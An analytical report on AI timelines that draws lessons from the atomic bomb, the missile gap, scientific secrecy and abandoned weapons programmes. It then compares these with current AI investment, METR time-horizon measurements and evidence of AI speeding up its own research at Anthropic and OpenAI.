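A comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the work, argues for an earlier date. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive is growing exponentially, about half of all such people will live within one doubling of its arrival. At 11 per cent annual growth, a doubling takes less than seven years. Someone who knew only that they were one of these people could conclude that AI was probably close. This seems weaker than the argument from failures, because people could have drawn the same conclusion in any earlier decade with similar growth. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until AI arrives and that people stop asking once it has.

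A count of failures leaves out other evidence, such as the discovery of fission. Five years after Szilard thought of the chain reaction, a forecaster using Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have estimated a 1 in 305 chance of achieving one in the next year. A year later, after one more failure, the estimate would have fallen to 1 in 306. But physicists who had read the news of fission in the meantime should have raised their estimates enormously.

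Davidson accepts that good direct evidence should take precedence over his method. For example, he says the number of transistors on a chip is better forecast from its own steady trend, and that people who trust specific arguments about AI should rely less on his results. His method is most useful to someone who finds those arguments unconvincing. Having "no idea" does not justify putting the chance of AGI at zero, because even a sceptical reading of past technologies gives a chance of around 1 per cent for a decade or so. The method does not estimate how sudden the arrival would be, which depends on how often technologies leap ahead of their trends.

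Nobody has shown that the method's probabilities are well calibrated. Davidson proposed a test but had not carried it out. It would involve listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and comparing the resulting probabilities with what happened.

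## How have decisions to race, keep secrets or stop changed the pace?

Davidson's method takes research effort as given and estimates how likely it is to succeed. But people decide how hard to try: governments sped up weapons programmes because they feared a rival, scientists hid results to slow an enemy down, and many countries gave up nuclear programmes. The more such choices affected the pace, the more AI forecasters have to predict decisions as well as technical progress.

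### Racing a rival who had dropped out

Many of the scientists who built the American atomic bomb joined the project because they feared a German one. Yet the German Army decided to cut back its programme in December 1941, nine months before the American project got top priority. Some people who worry about a race to build powerful AI call this a mistaken race. They argue that without the fear of Germany, the United States would not have spent 0.4 per cent of its GDP on the bomb in 1944, and nuclear weapons might have arrived up to a decade later. Einstein came to regret his letter to Roosevelt, and said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

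Ord thinks that racing Germany was nevertheless reasonable given what people knew at the time. German chemists had discovered fission, and their government took an early interest in it. The British programme began with a memorandum warning that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best defence was to be able to reply with another. The danger was real even in hindsight. In April 1942, three months before the Americans, German physicists showed that their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, but they failed to use this result to argue for a bigger programme. Ord accepts that the race also slightly accelerated the German effort, because Germany saw signs of American work.

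Reasonable or not, the fear sped up the bomb, possibly by a decade, though that seems a little high. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spies. Adding at least a year because it would not have had the example of Hiroshima suggests a delay of about eight years if nobody else had hurried. But the United States would have had its own reasons to hurry once it fell out with the Soviet Union.

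Better intelligence could have shown whether Germany was still trying to build a bomb. Ord is surprised that the Americans and British did so little to spy on the German programme until after D-Day in June 1944. He thinks some scientists might have stopped work if they had learned that Germany had given up in 1942. Before Germany gave up, accurate news would probably have made the Americans work faster. If the Germans had known about the American project in 1942, they would very likely have expanded their own.

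Ignorance of a rival's progress can also lead people to start dangerous work. In late 1942 American scientists realised that a reactor could produce radioactive poisons. They knew so little about Germany's progress that they feared it had been running a reactor for years, and by mid-1943 some of them were doing theoretical work on a weapon that would use such poisons. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try one.

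### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, believed he was taking part in another desperate race against a totalitarian enemy. In 1961, when the United States had about forty intercontinental missiles, he learned of a new estimate that the Soviets had four, all at one site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he said Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

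The table sets this case beside three others in which a government or its scientists overestimated a rival.

| What people feared | What was true | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Germany had cut back its programme | The Manhattan Project |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | About 30 of the main type in 1956, and only 93 ever built | Expanded the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers |
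| Hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles, 1957–61 | Four in 1961 | A crash programme to build missiles |
| Secret American biological weapons, 1970s | The United States had ended its programme in 1969 | The largest biological weapons programme in history |

The missile scare that followed Sputnik and the Gaither Report probably did much more to increase the number of missiles the United States built than to speed up their development. Critics of the missile race estimate that it brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years, but the dates don't support this for the technology itself. The Americans first tried to launch such a missile in June 1957, before Sputnik and the report. They had a fully successful test in November 1958, only a year after the report, so the scare cannot have saved five years of development.

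These cases are also selective, since governments sometimes underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. A forecaster should therefore expect each side's effort to depend on what it believes about the other, which may be an overestimate or an underestimate.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

To slow Germany down, Leo Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous findings only among themselves. Drawing on letters and interviews, Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work and suspected that he had patented it to make money.

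The discovery of fission made secrecy urgent. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would send a cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

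Fermi and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University had made the same discovery by mid-March, when German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold Columbia's papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing the papers.

On 31 March Szilard and another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Scientists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication could do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to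 hold back its results.

Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. His team also needed discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and an inaccurate press release had convinced them that the Americans had already published the main result. The French team's neutron measurement of 22 April persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

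According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of an official American history, the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed at this point. It recovered the following year. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Ord credits Szilard with stopping Fermi from publishing this. But in Weart's account, Fermi lost his temper at Szilard's suggestion, and George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi to keep the result secret.

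In June the Berkeley team's paper on neptunium drew protests from other physicists. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to let a committee check papers on fission before they were printed. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American scientists could publish on the subject, without any government involvement.

### Did secrecy delay anyone?

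Weart thinks publishing the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since Germany gave up graphite after measuring it wrongly. This is hard to prove. Ord notes that the Germans do not seem to have noticed the correct Soviet measurement of 1940, and they may have had no graphite pure enough to use anyway.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the AI safety research institute, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German programme "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that they may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems right, and it means that whether a secrecy campaign succeeded is a poor guide to whether it was worth trying.

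Joliot-Curie's refusal more clearly affected the pace. If he had agreed, the number of neutrons might have stayed unpublished until September 1939, when the war brought censorship to France, Germany and Britain. German physicists could have measured it themselves, but Weart says only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time. The plan might therefore have delayed Germany by a few months, while the British would have received the manuscripts.

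Secrecy sometimes gave information away. Ord writes that Soviet scientists realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war, the US government removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second version of the Smyth Report. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

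Keeping a whole field quiet can still slow it down. Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that American secrecy orders on patents reduced later inventions and commercial products based on those patents, even after the government lifted the orders. Outsiders may take a long time to look for something they have never heard of. But a determined spy knows where to look, and Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the wartime bomb programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that an AI developer should not plan to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the system safe, because it might have almost no lead.

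### Programmes that stopped

Countries have abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, according to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. It counts about 31 to 38 such programmes. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about three-quarters of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes this claim and notes that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards; most of them never built one.

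Sweden was among the first countries to consider building a nuclear bomb. According to International Policy Digest, scientists at its defence research agency had drawn up plans by the mid-1950s that might have led to a stockpile of 100 warheads. Sweden gave up on the bomb during the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. One reason was opposition within the governing Social Democratic party. The bomb would also have taken money from the rest of the armed forces, and Sweden concluded that it did not need one, as many of its officials expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

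The American biological weapons programme had gone much further, and had stockpiled weapons by the time President Nixon announced its end on 25 November 1969. The United States gave up little by ending it, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for biological weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision did not slow the technology down worldwide. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and expanded their own programme.

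AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a stricter test for refusal: people must have been able to expect substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Neither Sweden nor Nixon clearly passes, since both had selfish reasons to stop. Most countries banned human cloning, but Sandberg attributes the bans' success to very low demand, so it fails the test too.

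The best evidence that people have refused to pursue a valuable technology comes from fields other than weapons. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that holding back on such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. It attributes this restraint to ethics boards, which American law has required since 1974 and which have slowed medical research. If the estimate is even roughly right, institutions can resist an enormous incentive for decades, though it is not necessarily wise for them to do so. AI Impacts lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

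Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they easily forget technologies that nobody built or tend to assume that those technologies would never have worked. His own collection of about 160 candidate cases could overstate how common it is. He says that many of the cases need much more analysis, and he accepts that in some of them people stopped because they thought the technology was impossible, too expensive or unnecessary.

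The abandoned nuclear programmes are also limited as evidence about timelines. Sweden gave up its plans after the first bomb had been built, so its decision affected how many countries had the weapon but not when it first appeared. Decisions to stop can delay a technology's first arrival only if the leading developers make them.

### Would somebody have built it anyway?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s. Engineers finally built most of it by 1991, although manufacturing in Babbage's time was probably precise enough to build it.

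The conjecture has no deadline, so a delay of about 170 years is consistent with it, and even if it is true, it doesn't help predict a date. Sandberg himself argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, and he favours speeding up technologies that reduce risks relative to those that create them.

A more practical objection is that delay lets rivals catch up. Much of the Manhattan Project's cost came from haste, and other countries later built bombs for far less. Without the project, the argument goes, the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries might have built it at about the same time.

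How well this argument works depends on how much the followers rely on the leader. Suppose that the leader is L years ahead and pauses for P years, and that a share s of the pause also holds up the nearest follower, because it has fewer ideas to copy or less reason to hurry. The first arrival then moves back by the smaller of two numbers:

P and L + s × P

The table uses a lead of four years, the gap between the first American and Soviet tests. The values of s are invented.

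| Length of pause | Share that also delays the follower | Delay of the first arrival | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | 2 years | 2 years ahead |
| 6 years | None | 4 years | 2 years behind |
| 6 years | Half | 6 years | 1 year ahead |

For the bomb, the share was well above zero. The Soviet Union copied an American design and started its crash programme only after Hiroshima, so an American pause would have slowed it too. A delay might have had some advantages even if several countries had then built the bomb at about the same time. People who regret the nuclear race suggest that a bomb built after Stalin's death in March 1953 would have been easier to bring under international control. Others could reasonably fear that it would have been harder, because several new nuclear powers would have had to negotiate at once.

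Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they tend to work if a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority can make and enforce the decision. The opposite conditions tend to make bans fail. AI is a mixed case, since training the most capable models takes huge data centres but many companies and governments want the results.

In 2022, Maas compared AI with past cases of technological restraint and was fairly pessimistic about the chances of restraining it. Developers had often given up technologies that needed many years of work before they produced anything profitable, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent for AI. Companies can sell each improved model along the way, so they have a reason to continue even if they doubt they will reach powerful AI. If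 one company stops alone, it could delay the first powerful AI by much more than its lead only if its rivals depend heavily on its ideas or would slow down in response.

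## How far does AI development resemble these histories, and what does that suggest about its speed?

AI companies can sell each improved model while they work on the next, whereas the Manhattan Project had nothing to use or sell until the end. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written by Martin and Halina in about 2019, lists five more differences. The bomb's builders had the basic science in place from the start, a clearly defined problem, an unusual concentration of talent, almost unlimited money and a frightening enemy. Martin and Halina thought AI had none of these and was more like the electrical grid, which began in the private sector, grew piecemeal and gradually joined up with older systems.

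Their point about money is now out of date. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in modern prices, and thought the world might invest that much in AI over several decades. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is $30 billion every 13 days, although not all of it was for AI.

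The point about science is weaker than it looks, because in September 1942 nobody had achieved a chain reaction and the work on implosion still lay ahead. The other three differences are stronger. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test that they had succeeded, but AI researchers still disagree about how to recognise general intelligence. The leading AI researchers work for competing companies, not on one project. Those companies are racing each other, but none faces a threat comparable to a Nazi bomb.

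| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Intercontinental missile, 1950s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | One government, top priority | Two rival governments | Several rival companies, mostly private money |
| Route | Several promising methods, none proven | Theory half a century old | One main method, which may or may not be enough |
| Main constraints | Uranium-235, plutonium, implosion | Engines, guidance, re-entry | Chips, electricity and possibly ideas |
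| Secrecy | Almost total | Enough for large errors about Soviet numbers | Products public, newest models and methods private |
| Useful along the way | No | Yes, as shorter-range missiles | Yes, as products |

AI is more like the missile than the bomb in that it is useful during its development, and outsiders can test each model that companies release. But outsiders see progress late. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three internal models in the autumn of 2026 that were better than any the public had seen. The company finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A delay of some months is short compared with the three years the Manhattan Project stayed hidden, but it matters more in a field moving this fast.

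### Six times the Manhattan Project's share

The four companies planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, which is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, or six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Fitzgerald puts their guidance at $720–740 billion as of late October. The percentage is based on Berg and Ho (2025), who calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* that the project's peak of 0.4 per cent of GDP would be about $122 billion today, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. The companies' true share is probably slightly lower, because the economy has grown since they wrote. BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), gives real growth at annual rates of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third. Even Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four, would pass 0.4 per cent by itself.

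These percentages don't measure the same thing. The Manhattan Project's figure covers everything it spent on one goal, including wages. The companies' figure leaves out researchers' pay but includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing, data centres abroad and the chips used to answer customers' questions. An unknown share of it goes towards building better models, and the four rivals duplicate much of that work. The comparison shows that AI now has money on a wartime scale, but not that AI research gets six times the effort that the bomb did.

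The companies also expect to make a profit, so investors can slow them down. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, summarising a Financial Times report, says Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Customers seem more committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

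Supply can also limit AI development, even when money is available. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem because it had to compete with other war work for supplies.

### What a national project would add

Berg and Ho estimated how many arithmetic operations the US government could use to train a single AI model if it pooled the country's resources. For one estimate, they assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 per cent of GDP, the share that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. They assumed that 80 per cent of the budget would go on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power every year. The chips would then train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, performing 1.2 × 10^29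 operations. Another estimate, extrapolated from sales of AI chips, was about 3 × 10^29.

Berg and Ho's main figure is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. They think this would put the project about two years ahead of the normal trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have typically taken about five years to build, but they think the government could divert enough of the gas-fired capacity already due in 2027 to the project.

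The four companies' spending in 2026 is about three times the yearly budget that Berg and Ho assumed, so a national project might now contribute less by adding money than by concentrating computing power. They estimate that merging the country's AI computing under one organisation would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. They also warn that developers have to test each increase in scale before attempting the next, which takes time however much money they have.

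Their estimate is of computing power, which nobody can reliably convert into abilities. In 1941 the MAUD committee could calculate roughly how powerful a uranium bomb would be before anyone had built one. AI researchers can often predict how a larger model will score on a familiar test, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether it could run a company or do original science.

### Is an idea missing?

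Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known argument in 2024 that scaling and engineering are enough to produce powerful AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay that disputes some of his political conclusions, summarises his reasoning. Spending, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each grow about a hundredfold. Learning by doing and "unhobbling" (removing obstacles that stop models from using abilities they already have) would add another factor of ten to a hundred. The resulting models could automate all cognitive jobs. If he is right, most of the remaining work is routine, and the present level of investment should bring powerful AI fairly soon.

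Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, disagrees. Alliancy, a French business magazine, reported in September 2026 that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI must learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan, and that training mainly on text will not achieve this. In 2019, Martin and Halina made the related argument that a crash programme is a risky investment in a field whose principles are still unknown.

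If LeCun is right, language models are like the Classical Super, the hydrogen-bomb design that researchers could not make work in nine years. But calculations kept showing that the Classical Super would fail, whereas language models have kept improving on most of what researchers can measure. A complete dead end therefore looks unlikely. Language models could still reach a partial one if there is an ability they can't acquire and the tests don't measure it. Continued disagreement among experts is weak evidence either way, since Korzekwa found such disagreement before nearly every major advance.

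The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with how quickly AI is adopted than with whether an idea is missing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. It argues that adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change, so AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Penicillin had a similar delay, taking four years to get from the first Oxford patient to ordinary American pharmacies even with wartime backing. The PYMNTS survey also fits their argument, since 73 per cent of large American companies expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, although many expected to wait years for a payoff.

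Slow adoption would do more to delay AI's effects than to delay its invention. It also matters less inside AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else has it and have a strong incentive to do so.

### From minutes to a working week

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the most widely quoted measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In January 2026, METR estimated this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 the tests had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

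On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

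*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had also found tenfold growth, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but they would not be able to keep up that pace once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. According to November's figures, the slowdown had not started.

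The horizon is easy to misread. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the original tasks came from software engineering, but people often share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers in general. A 50 per cent success rate is also far from reliable. If a project has four week-long tasks, each with an even chance of success, there is only a 6 per cent chance that all four succeed. For the longest tasks, METR also relies on estimates of how long people would take.

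METR's new tests also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse on it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. The models' poor results on judgement tasks are probably the best current evidence that some step remains, although they do not show whether that step requires a new idea or only better training.

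### Tests and real work

Real research tasks are harder for AI than METR's tests. OpenAI tracks how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeed at work its researchers give them, and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the results.

| Time a person would need | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, autumn 2026 |
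|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time at real tasks of around three hours, whereas the equivalent figure in METR's tests is about 40 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real tasks should replace forecasts based on tests. He also says the gap is widening, because the length of real task that the agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

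He is right about the level, but the growth is less clear from OpenAI's figures. In the autumn the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. If it drops by the same amount with another doubling in length, agents would now succeed about 24 per cent of the time at tasks of 8 to 16 hours. That is roughly their success rate in March on tasks a quarter as long. Two doublings of task length in seven or eight months would be close to METR's rate. This calculation goes beyond the tasks OpenAI reported, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the kinds of work they hand over. Still, AI could be improving quickly at real work from a much lower starting point.

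Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Progress on this scale has been steady, perhaps with a slight acceleration. But a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of practical ability, so a 15-point gain could matter much more at one level than at another.

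### AI that does AI research

No weapon in these histories could help design its successor. Computers are the nearest precedent, because engineers used them to design faster computers, and hydrogen-bomb designers needed them too. But those computers only did calculations, while people chose the problems, wrote the programs and interpreted the results. AI could eventually do all of this. If better AI speeds up AI research, the next improvement arrives sooner and speeds up research further, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Base rates from earlier technologies don't account for a feedback loop this strong.

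Companies' own figures suggest that the loop has started, with people still in charge. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day by the autumn, up from 0.5. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring model training but only 29 per cent of tasks in building environments for training and testing models. Researchers said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

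OpenAI has also said that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework described this level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

AI can do more of the work without speeding it up. Anthropic's warning line is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contradicts the view that there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its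 companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the line in July.

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. The result surprised some informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

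Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, the other 20 per cent of the increase would have brought Anthropic to 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore have multiplied its progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

This evidence is weaker than a measurement of the whole industry would be. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers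 therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of the Smyth Report had to rely on what the censors left in.

The Epoch index and METR's finding measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The index tracks the best public model from any company, whereas METR included Anthropic's unreleased models and compared the company with its own past. One company can double its pace while the best public models improve only slightly faster than before. The evidence that Anthropic's pace doubled is fairly good, but nobody has shown a doubling across the industry.

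### The part that does not speed up

Work that AI can't speed up limits the total gain, however fast the rest becomes. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If half the work becomes ten times faster, this is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or only about 1.8.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | No time at all |
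|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The formula can reconcile two figures from Anthropic. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, yet the company's pace of progress only doubled. A 12-fold gain on 55 per cent of the work would make the work overall almost exactly twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the true gain on individual tasks is probably smaller and may cover more of the work.

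An OpenAI survey of 101 research staff suggests a more modest benefit. The typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. If they valued the remaining 60 per cent with agents as much as the full team without them, they were valuing the agents as much as a 1.7-fold increase in team size.

Physical limits could make parts of AI development hard to speed up. Training runs take time, experiments need chips, and new data centres need power. The Manhattan Project had similar limits, since more calculation would not have made Oak Ridge enrich uranium much faster. Judgement about what to try next could also be hard to speed up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

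The formula also assumes that the division of work stays fixed. Researchers with fast, cheap coding can redesign their experiments to use less of whatever is scarce, and better models may take over work that people have to do today. These changes would increase the share of work that speeds up over time, which corresponds to moving down the table. The overall speedup would stay limited to about two times only if AI remained unable to speed up half the work.

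### How the same facts give 2027 and 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. It speeds up AI research so much that AI far surpasses people in general ability by the end of that year. Thezvi says METR's finding puts the speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. Naam replies that the group's original and more recent forecasts both greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

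The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, is 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050, half the 80 per cent chance of arrival by 2100.

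These dates refer to different achievements. A superhuman coder needs to excel only at coding, while the panel's definition requires AI to excel at every kind of office work, including law, management and teaching. Both forecasts could be right if coding is unusually easy to automate.

Differences in the time horizon cannot explain the whole gap. The table shows when the horizon, starting from November 2026, would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year.

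| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, METR's tests | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3 hours, OpenAI's own research tasks | September 2029 | May 2032 |

Even the slowest case is 18 years earlier than the panel's date of 2050. A forecaster who accepts that date must expect the trend to slow sharply, or believe that AI could complete year-long technical projects and still be worse than good professionals at other work. The second belief is reasonable, because the models have done poorly on judgement.

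The forecasts also depend on how far AI speeds up its own development. If the panel's date represents 24 years of progress at the pace before October 2025, the same progress would take until 2043 at a steady 1.4 times that pace, and until 2038 at twice that pace. If the pace is double now and doubles again every year, the same progress would take just over three years, until 2029. The panel may already have allowed for some acceleration, which would make these dates too early. It answered in April and May 2026, before METR's review, and the institute itself says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

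If judgement keeps half of AI research at human speed, self-improvement should therefore bring the panel's date forward by at most about 12 years. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be right only if AI learns that judgement or makes up for lacking it by running many more experiments.
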